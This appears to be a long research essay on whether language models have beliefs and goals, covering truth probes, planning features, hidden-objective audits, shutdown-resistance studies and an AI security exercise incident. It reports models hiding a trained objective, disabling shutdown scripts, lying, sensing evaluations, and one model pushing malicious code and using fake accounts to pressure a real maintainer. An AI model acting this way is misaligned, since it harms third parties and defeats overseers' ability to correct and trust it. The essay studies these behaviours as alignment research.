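The three new prompts for the evaluation probe would separate properties that occurred together in its original test data. Researchers have spent several years running similar tests of a more ambitious claim, that a direction in a language model's activations records what the model takes to be true. Such a direction would be a good candidate for a belief in the representationalist's sense, and researchers could use it to detect when a model states something it takes to be false.

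### Searching for truth with and without labels

The early experiments, from 2022 to 2024, used models that are now long out of date, but researchers still argue about the results. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model needs some notion of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what comes next. For example, a text that states that the sun orbits the earth may well go on to call this an old misconception.

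Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For five of the topics, they took facts from tables and made false sentences by replacing the correct value with one from another row. One false sentence, for example, gave hydrogen's atomic number as 34 instead of 1. They then trained a small neural network on all the topics but one to classify sentences as true or false from a model's activations, and tested it on the remaining topic. Its average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another. With activations from the older model BERT, its accuracy was only 54%, so the wording alone did not reveal which sentences were true.

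This method needs sentences that people have already labelled as true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no". From each text's activation they subtracted the average for that answer, to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word. They then looked for a direction that assigns the two texts probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, with the lowest average value of

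$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This method, contrast-consistent search, got 71.2% of answers right on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It also seemed robust to misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is consistent with the model still having the right answers while giving wrong ones.

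### The negation test

Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained hardly any negations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether this mattered. They trained the same kind of probe on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

The test compares the hypothesis that the probe tracks truth with the hypothesis that it tracks whether the things a sentence names usually go together.

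| Sentence | If the probe tracks truth | If it tracks what goes together |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | High | High |
| Paris is in Spain | Low | Low |
| Paris is not in France | Low | High |
| Paris is not in Spain | High | Low |

The first two rows show the kind of sentence in the original dataset. Swapping the rows of a table makes a sentence false by pairing things that don't belong together, so without negations, a sentence is true exactly when it pairs things that do. Every result on such sentences is equally probable under both hypotheses, so more sentences of this kind would not have favoured either one.

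The probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of affirmative statements of scientific fact. Probes that tracked truth should do about as well on the negated versions, while probes that tracked which terms tend to go together should get most of them wrong and score about 18%. These probes scored 37 to 41%. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, the score rose to between 53 and 60%, still not much better than guessing.

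Suppose the probe gets 40 of 100 negated sentences right, and treat the sentences as independent. The likelihood ratio in favour of "goes together" is

$$\left(\frac{0.82}{0.18}\right)^{60-40} \approx 10^{13}$$

This result overwhelmingly favors the association hypothesis over the truth hypothesis, but the association hypothesis is almost certainly false too, because it predicted 18% and the observed figure was 40%. A probe that followed truth on about a third of the sentences and association on the rest would fit much better, since $0.34 \times 82\% + 0.66 \times 18\%$ is about 40%. The test therefore refutes the claim that these probes had isolated truth, but it doesn't establish what they had found instead.

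### What consistency leaves open

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, using sentences paired with their negations. The probes reached a low loss but were right only 50 to 57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At two of the three layers tested, they had mostly learned to detect which sentence in each pair contained a negation.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any property that divides the questions into two groups can achieve the best possible loss, even if it has nothing to do with truth. Let $h$ be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for those in the other, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The two probabilities add up to 1, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero.

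The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that the search will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took film reviews for a model to classify as positive or negative and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. In a subtler version, Alice answered questions about companies wrongly because she disliked capitalism, and the prompt did not state her opinion on the final question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given.

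Farquhar and colleagues worry that a capable model will represent many people's beliefs, because doing so helps it predict what they write, and that each person's beliefs will be about as consistent as the model's own. More consistency checks would then not help identify the model's own beliefs. They do not claim to have found Alice's beliefs inside the model. In the version with a stated opinion, the probe may have detected only whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice or each appeared once.

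### Making a model treat false statements as true

A probe that reads truth accurately may still read something the model ignores. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, therefore tried to change a model's verdicts. They found a direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements about cities, both plain and negated, from the average for true ones. Then they gave the model statements about Spanish vocabulary, each followed by "This statement is:", and added the direction to the activations at the end of each false statement. They measured the effect as

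$$\frac{D_{\text{edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

where $D$ is the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and the subscripts refer to edited false statements, ordinary false statements and ordinary true ones. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled the edited false statements as confidently as true ones.

In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, adding the direction to false statements had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97. It is impressive that a direction learned from statements about cities controls whether the model labels statements about Spanish words true or false. But a direction learned from nonfactual text, by contrasting likely and unlikely last words, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. On plain Spanish statements, truth and likelihood are almost the same thing, with a correlation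 of 0.95. On negated ones the correlation is −0.89, because the likeliest word after "does not mean" is the correct translation, which makes the statement false. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would have been a much better test of whether the direction represents truth or likelihood.

Marks and Tegmark have other evidence that a truth signal differs from a likelihood signal. Probes they trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true from false statements in datasets where the true ones tend to be improbable. But they acknowledge that their statements can't rule out that the truth probes track a property such as "commonly believed" instead.

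### What a failed probe shows

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations by proposing that truth occupies two dimensions instead of one. Their classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

The geometry is worth working through. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Whether the named things go together is then $\tau \times s$. The proposal amounts to saying that an activation is roughly

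$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau s\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction that reverses under negation. If the training data contains no negations, $s$ is always 1, so a simple probe learns the sum $t_G + t_P$ and can't tell the two parts apart. If they are perpendicular, the probe's score for a negated sentence is proportional to

$$\tau \left(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\right)$$

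The probe gets negations right if the general direction is stronger, gets them backwards if the other direction is stronger, and does no better than chance if the two are equally strong.

The balance between $t_G$ and $t_P$ changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on affirmative sentences at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, it separated true affirmative sentences from false ones almost perfectly. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to zero from layers 4 to 10, so it ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction $t_G$ dominated, and the same kind of probe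 handled negations well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes only one stage of the computation.

Probing only layer 7 would have revealed no truth signal that survives negation, although the model computes one a few layers later. A failed probe is therefore good evidence that the direction it tested doesn't track truth, but much weaker evidence that the model has no state that does. If half of all reasonable probes would miss such a state when it was there, a single failure only halves the odds that it exists. Further failures add less evidence than they seem to if the probes share a layer or a dataset.

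The choice of layer alone does not explain the results of the original negation test. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layer and two others near the end, where the findings of Poulis and colleagues suggest the probes should have succeeded. They also used an older model, a more complicated probe and different sentences, any of which could explain the different results.

### Role-play and models trained to lie

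A model playing a flat-earther says things it would otherwise deny, so researchers can use such roles to separate truth from what the current speaker would say. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the models' normal assistant character and half from 15 characters with false views, including a Ptolemaic astronomer and a phrenologist. They counted a response as true if it agreed with what the assistant normally says, and kept only questions that the assistant got right.

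They tested eight earlier probes on these responses. With Llama 3.3 70B, most reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a strange character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt. A probe that reads activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?" dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. A version of Marks and Tegmark's probe adapted to conversations fell only from 0.899 to 0.885.

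Even the stable probes tracked something besides truth, which seems to have been whether a response was the one the model was supposed to give. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. A probe that tracked only truth would score "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, above "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Seven of the eight probes scored below chance on such pairs, and the adapted truth probe scored 0.105. The eighth did well on this test but ranked answers completely backwards in another.

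Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, some of them accompanied by an instruction to answer incorrectly. In this data, the true answer was sometimes both disobedient and very improbable. The new probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test and on two others, in which truth conflicted with likelihood or with a character's private opinion. The researchers chose the training data to remove such confusions, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. The 0.976 is better evidence, although the true answer in that test was also the improbable and disobedient one.

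In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a role changes the truth signal itself. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and scored claims those figures would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training raised these claims' scores by only 0.05, and the model defended the claims just 14% of the time when challenged. By contrast, after training that made the model misbehave in general, the scores of false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended the false claims in the test set 56% of the time. The truth signal and the rate at which the model defended claims therefore moved together, as one would expect of a belief.

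The scores before the role-play training are harder to explain with a pure truth signal. The historical claims scored 0.43 after the training, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before it. A modern model presumably treats the existence of the aether as clearly false, so a pure truth signal should have put these claims near zero. A signal that partly tracks how often people have asserted a claim would put them near 0.38.

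The hardest test so far uses models trained to lie. Cooney (2026, *Did you lie?*) built 13 such models and verified their hidden beliefs from their written reasoning and from held-out tasks. Detectors that had worked on models merely told to lie did much worse on these models. Even the probe that uses the follow-up question, the best of the activation-based detectors, did much worse. A judge that read the models' reasoning remained fairly accurate, at 82%, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

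### Scoring the four conditions

The evidence that truth signals are accurate is strong for settled facts but weaker for anything a model has to work out. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions became unreliable when checking a statement required counting through a list or doing several steps of arithmetic. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) recovered a truth signal from sentences in models' reasoning with just over 69% accuracy, and found it entangled with the pattern of the reasoning. The accuracy requirement covers only questions that the model ought to get right, so some of these failures may not violate it.

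Coherence has improved since 2023, because probes at suitable layers now handle negation. In behavioural tests, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also found that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions about the same belief. But *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that a probe's reading of a claim often changes with surrounding sentences that should not affect the claim's truth.

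Evidence is mixed on whether a model represents truth the same way across different kinds of statements. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and these probes classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. In their 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also offers preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models. But the direction still varies with the layer, the type of task, and whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness.

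Use is the most important condition and has the least evidence. The interventions on Llama 2 changed a verdict that the prompt had requested. *Truth-value judgment in language models* goes further by showing that moving a premise along the supposed belief direction also affected where a conclusion fell on it, which looks like a small piece of inference. But this does not show that the state guides what a model does when nobody has asked it about truth, such as which item it recommends taking out into the rain.

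| Condition | Score | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong for settled facts, weak for claims that need working out | Success on multi-step problems that the model demonstrably solves |
| Coherence | Moderate | Readings that stay the same when irrelevant context changes |
| Uniformity | Moderate in capable models, with many exceptions | One method of reading that works across tasks and instructions |
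| Use | Weak to moderate | Edits that change practical decisions in the way a changed belief would |

The evidence justifies saying that capable models have an internal state that separates true from false statements about well-known matters, and that models can use it when judging such statements. Calling this state a belief is a reasonable hypothesis for these cases, but not yet a finding. A probe may be accurate on statements about capital cities, but its readings on disputed questions or suspected lies deserve much less trust than that accuracy suggests.

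### Rivals that survive

Association, likelihood and obedience to instructions no longer explain the best current probe's results well. Neither does the idea that the probe tracks what the model's character would say, since it favoured the round earth even when the model was playing a flat-earther.

But the assistant is a speaker too, and von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that it answers truthfully, so their data cannot distinguish what the model takes to be true from what the assistant would normally say. The two differ in Cooney's models, which were trained to say what they do not believe, and the older detectors did badly on these models, as the assistant hypothesis predicts. But the detectors would also have done badly if the training had moved the truth direction, leaving the probes pointing the wrong way. Something like this did happen in Sturgeon and colleagues' misbehaving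 Llama model, where the new truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the old one (identical directions would give 1). Retraining the newer probe on simple facts inside each lying model, then testing it on the lies, would help to separate these explanations.

The signals may also track what is widely believed, and the aether example gives this explanation some support. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers another explanation in its subtitle, that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness. If so, a model that confidently recalls a common error would look much like one that recalls a fact.

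Acceptance is harder to rule out, but one test by von Klinski and colleagues bears on it. They gave the model a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, along with examples that followed the rule, and the new probe still ranked the true answers higher. If the probed state only recorded what the model accepted for the task, the probe should have ranked the false answers higher. But the model might have kept accepting the ordinary facts as a background assumption while answering under the rule. The test Friedman and Duede proposed would help check for that.

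## Whether internal plans and objectives are goals

Researchers can use a single sentence to test whether a model takes something to be true, but they can't establish that it has a goal from a single action. Suppose an agent emails a report to a colleague every week. It may want the colleague to have the report, or it may just be following a habit or a fixed plan. To find out, researchers could disable its email account. An agent with only a habit would keep trying to send the email, while one following a fixed plan would get stuck at the blocked step. An agent that wanted the colleague to have the report would put it in a shared folder or ask somebody to pass it on, and would do nothing if the colleague already had a copy.

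In the changed-means test, researchers alter the obstacles or the available means and see whether the system takes different actions towards the same outcome. The new obstacles should be unlike those in training, because a long enough list of habits can cope with any fixed set. For an interpretationist, passing would be enough to attribute a goal. A representationalist would also want to find an internal state that stays the same while the actions change, and that makes the system pursue a different outcome when edited.

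### Plans that researchers can edit

The clearest internal evidence comes from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure.

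The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed a route that the agent had not yet taken. The researchers then designed levels with a short route and a long one. When they edited the activations so that the decoded plan followed the long route, the agent tended to take it.

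The agent therefore has a plan that exists before the moves and helps cause them. It also does well on the behavioural test, since it solves levels with new arrangements of walls, boxes and targets. But the edits changed the route, not the outcome. Training always rewarded the same outcome, so the preference for it could be spread through all the weights that turn a board into a plan, with no separate state that represents "boxes on targets" as the thing to achieve.

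Language models also plan, at least over a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyme. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". In a sample of 25 poems, adding features for a chosen word led the model to end the line with that word about 70% of the time.

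The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" looks like finding another way to rhyme. But when the switch was to "green", the model wrote a sensible line to fit that word, even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". If a goal of rhyming had controlled the plan, we would expect the model to abandon "green". A strong edit might override such a goal, so this is only weak evidence against it. The experiment does establish a local plan, in which a chosen word shapes the words before it.

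Function vectors are more general. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) gave models a few examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and identified the attention heads that contributed most to continuing the pattern. They averaged each head's output over many prompts and added the averages to get one vector per task. A model given only the word "common" answers "rare" when the vector for opposites is inserted. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, inserting such vectors raised average accuracy on six tasks from about 6% to 58% when the prompts contained no examples.

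The same vector leads to different words for different inputs, but that doesn't show that the model has a goal, since a calculator's square-root key also gives different results for different numbers. These experiments don't test whether the model, when prevented from reaching an outcome one way, would reach it another way. A simple test would be to forbid the word "rare" and see whether the same vector then leads to "unusual".

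### What these states lack as intentions

The philosopher Iwan Williams compares rhyme features and function vectors with human intentions in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*. An intention is closer to action than a desire is. Someone can want both to eat chocolate cake and to lose weight, but someone who intends to eat the cake has decided. Williams looks for five properties of intentions: they direct behaviour instead of describing the world, can concern the distant future, can be abstract, take part in planning, and involve commitment.

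Williams finds good evidence of abstraction, since the vector for opposites works for many words, and some evidence of reach into the future. Friedman and Duede put that reach at ten or more tokens, which is still far shorter than the reach of a human intention such as planning to retire at 65. The evidence for planning is also fairly strong in the rhyming case. A feature for the required sound activates several candidate words, much as having an end leads a person to think of means, and the candidates then constrain the rest of the line.

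Whether these states direct behaviour is less clear. Activating them causes the behaviour, but some philosophers think a thing's function depends on what it was selected for, as hearts were selected for pumping blood. The first and longest phase of a language model's training rewards it for predicting text that other people wrote. A "rabbit" feature that arose in this phase may have been useful for predicting how someone else's poem would continue, which would make it closer to a belief than to an intention. Later training on the model's own output could give the same feature the function of directing behaviour, so the answer may differ from model to model.

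Williams finds that the model's plans resemble human intentions least in their commitment to a single outcome. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together and both influence the line, and repeated runs can end in different words. A person who has decided on a holiday in Denmark does not also partly intend to spend the same week in Thailand. Williams suspects the difference comes from the basic design of these models, which keep many features active at once because biasing the output is usually good enough.

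Friedman and Duede reply that people commonly keep a plan B in mind, and often choose plan A partly because it leaves plan B open. This weakens the argument from rival candidates. But commitment also involves stability, and someone with a plan B still sticks to plan A until there is a reason to switch. Researchers could test for stability by interrupting the model halfway through a line and changing the words so far. A model committed to "rabbit" should switch to "habit" when the words no longer suit a rabbit, but not after an irrelevant change of the same size. If the features only bias the output, either kind of change might cause a switch.

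### Looking for an agent's goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model read a text map of a grid between 7 and 15 squares wide and moved one square at a time around walls towards a goal square.

On some maps, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. It did so and reached the goal in every attempt. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up 17% of the time, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. A model with a goal would fetch the key to open the door, but some of this model's successes may be due to a habit of going to keys even when they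 are useless.

The researchers then trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations. Using activations from before the model began to reason, a probe consisting of a small neural network got about 70% of squares right and placed the goal square, on average, less than two steps from its true position. But a model would also need to know where the goal square is in order to avoid it, so calling this knowledge the model's goal confuses a belief about the map with a desire.

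The mistakes are more informative, since an agent that misreads the map may go the wrong way while still trying to reach the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the decoded one. But when there are few walls, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square, so even a randomly placed goal would make about half of the mistakes look correct. On maps with few walls the figure was above 80%, which suggests that the decoded maps do explain some errors. However, the true maps predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded ones did (87% against 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes), whereas one would expect the opposite if the model were following the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having to choose a single square when the probe's output is ambiguous. Allowing several candidate squares raised the agreement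 above that for the true map, but a looser standard would raise it in any case.

A decoder also predicted the model's planned moves. It got the next move right 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before and 25% for random guessing. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because sensible routes often run straight and rarely double back.

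Preliminary interventions gave the weakest results. The researchers patched in activations from a map on which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the map's tokens or just before the answer. Patching every layer at the map's tokens is much like showing the model another map. Patching single layers at the kind of position where the probes had read the map had no useful effect. There is therefore good evidence that this agent carries information relevant to its goal, but little evidence that the decoded states direct its actions.

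### A hidden objective that researchers put there

Researchers can test a method for finding goals only on a model whose goals they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to have an objective they had chosen. They made up 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned about the biases from invented documents, and further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five without being trained to.

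Because of the five extra biases, this model comes closer to passing the changed-means test than the other language models discussed here. It changed its behaviour when it received new information about what earns a high score, as it should if it was pursuing high scores. But it may instead have been imitating the kind of AI system it associated with the documents. One way to tell would be to inform it that reward models no longer give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and see whether it stops adding chocolate.

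Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoder features, searches of the training data and behavioural tricks. One trick that works on this model is to have it write the user's side of a conversation, because it learned to conceal the objective only when speaking as the assistant.

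Knowing the right answer made it possible to score the teams, so the audit is good evidence that such methods can find a hidden objective. It says much less about ordinary models. The teams had only a model with something to hide, so the exercise could not measure how often they would have raised a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that one ordinary model in 100 has a hidden objective, and that an audit detects every real one but also reports one in 10% of the models that have none. The probability that a reported objective is real is then

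$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 9\%$$

This objective was probably also easier to find than most would be. It came from documents on a narrow subject, which left evidence in the training data and made the model more likely to develop features for that subject. A goal that arose unplanned from rewards on thousands of different tasks might leave no such evidence and produce no such features.

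### Models that resisted being shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported an experiment in which models working through a series of maths problems learned that asking for the next one would shut down the computer. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on. People could easily attribute this to a goal of self-preservation, especially if they already expected AI systems to develop one.

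Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, noticed that the prompt gave the model two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They specified that allowing the shutdown came first, even if this left problems unfinished. In a separate test, they removed the conflict by asking for the shutdown after the last problem. The rival explanations predict different results from these changes.

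| Explanation | If shutdown has explicit priority | If shutdown comes after the last problem |
|---|---|---|
| A strong goal of staying switched on | Resists | Resists |
| Playing the part of a machine that fears shutdown | Probably resists | Probably resists |
| A goal of finishing the task at any cost | Resists | Complies |
| A trained habit of working around obstacles | Could do either | Complies |
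| Uncertainty about which instruction matters more | Complies | Complies |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main model studied, complied in both cases. The clarified instruction also ended the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. This rules out a strong goal of survival in these models, at least in this setting, and makes the role-play explanation unlikely. A model hiding such a goal from its testers would presumably have hidden it in the original version too. The results are still consistent with a trained habit of continuing a task, provided that the habit gives way to a clear order. They are also consistent with a weak preference for staying on that explicit instructions outweigh, but they can be explained without one.

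The finding does not cover every model. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) found that some models interfered with the shutdown even when told not to, in up to 97% of attempts. The rate depended on how clearly the prompt stated the instruction and on how far it suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Ambiguity alone would not explain why suggesting a threat to survival changed the rate. A goal of self-preservation would explain it, but so would role-play that draws on stories about threatened machines.

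### The cybertesting incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a security exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

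The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have taken them for part of the exercise. If so, the attack would not show that it wanted to succeed at any cost. AISI and Anthropic each investigated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI went back to the point just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work from which the model would continue, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. AISI then either let the model carry on, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

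If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, yet it continued the attack in every sample, even after all 16 edits. The belief it reported when asked therefore does not explain what it did. But the questions and the task were separate continuations of the same summary, so while working on the task, the model may never have drawn the conclusion it gave when questioned. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

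An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues are rightly concerned about those three, but the other 22 matter at least as much for explaining the behaviour. A model determined to use this route should have ignored the prohibition, as this one had ignored the information. The results are closer to what we would expect from a model that treats anything not forbidden as permitted. Unclear limits therefore seem to be part of the cause, as they were in the shutdown study, but they can't be the whole cause, because the model sometimes attacked even when explicitly told not to.

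AISI hypothesises that this was "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's wish to complete the task distorted its judgement of the evidence. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

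This is suggestive, but a model that had learned from experience that such exercises are simulated would lean the same way without any motive. The maintainer was also real in every version, so the model had good arguments for saying so and less need for bad ones. A better test would reverse the incentive, so that the model could continue only by concluding that somebody was real. A model with a motive to continue should then give bad arguments for "real", while a model that only expected exercises to be simulated should make the same mistakes as before.

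AISI also ran eight models through 100 other simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Giving up only when the available routes are closed is roughly the behavior that the changed-means test is meant to detect, so it is reasonable to say that Mythos 5 had the goal of completing its task during these runs. The runs don't show whether that goal is stable, because every scenario was a security exercise and a habit of persistence trained for such exercises would produce the same results. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions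 than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of the training to check.

The models may also have been role-playing. Most of them, including Mythos 5, stated more often that the online services they were using were real than that they were simulated, which counts against their having thought everything was pretend. But both kinds of statement often occurred in the same run, and the models often treated targets outside the exercise as intended parts of it. No replay tested for role-play by removing the attacker role while keeping the rest of the task the same.

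The later models' better results are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, but newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. A model that no longer puts the task above other people's interests would behave the same way here as one that has noticed the test. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by suppressing an internal signal of evaluation awareness, but they would need one they trusted more than the existing probes.

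### Why goals have weaker support than beliefs

The evidence that language models have lasting goals is weaker than the evidence that they have beliefs. For beliefs, researchers have found an internal state that separates true from false statements on many subjects, and have changed a model's verdicts by editing it. For goals, they have found a representation of a word the model plans to write, a vector for a task, and a rough map of where a goal square lies. Nobody has yet shown that a single internal state in an ordinary language model keeps the outcome the same while the model changes how it reaches it.

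Part of the reason is the lack of labelled examples that Chalmers pointed out, since researchers know a model's objective only when they have installed it themselves. Claims about goals are also uncertain because they depend on uncertain claims about beliefs. In the cybertesting incident, it is hard to say how little Mythos 5 cared about harming the maintainer without knowing whether it believed at the time that the maintainer was a real person.

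The case for attributing goals is stronger when a prompt assigns them. An interpretationist can fairly say that an agent that fetches a key to open a door wants to finish the task. There is much less evidence of the kind of goal that scheming would require. In the shutdown study and the cybertesting incident, where it was most tempting to infer such a goal, the experiments mostly linked the behavior to the assigned task and how clearly its limits were stated.

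## Whether plain-language readouts of activations reveal beliefs

Anthropic's newer models behaved better in AISI's simulated security exercises, either because of better training or because they had noticed the test. A model can notice a test without mentioning it, which researchers call unverbalised evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI figures suggesting that this has become more common. When AISI asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Asking afterwards may overstate awareness, since the question may lead a model to put together clues that it had missed. Reading the suspicion from the activations while the model is working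 would be better, and several tools are now meant to do this in plain English.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

Anthropic's claim that Claude believed it was being evaluated rests on a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, must reproduce the original activation from those passages alone.

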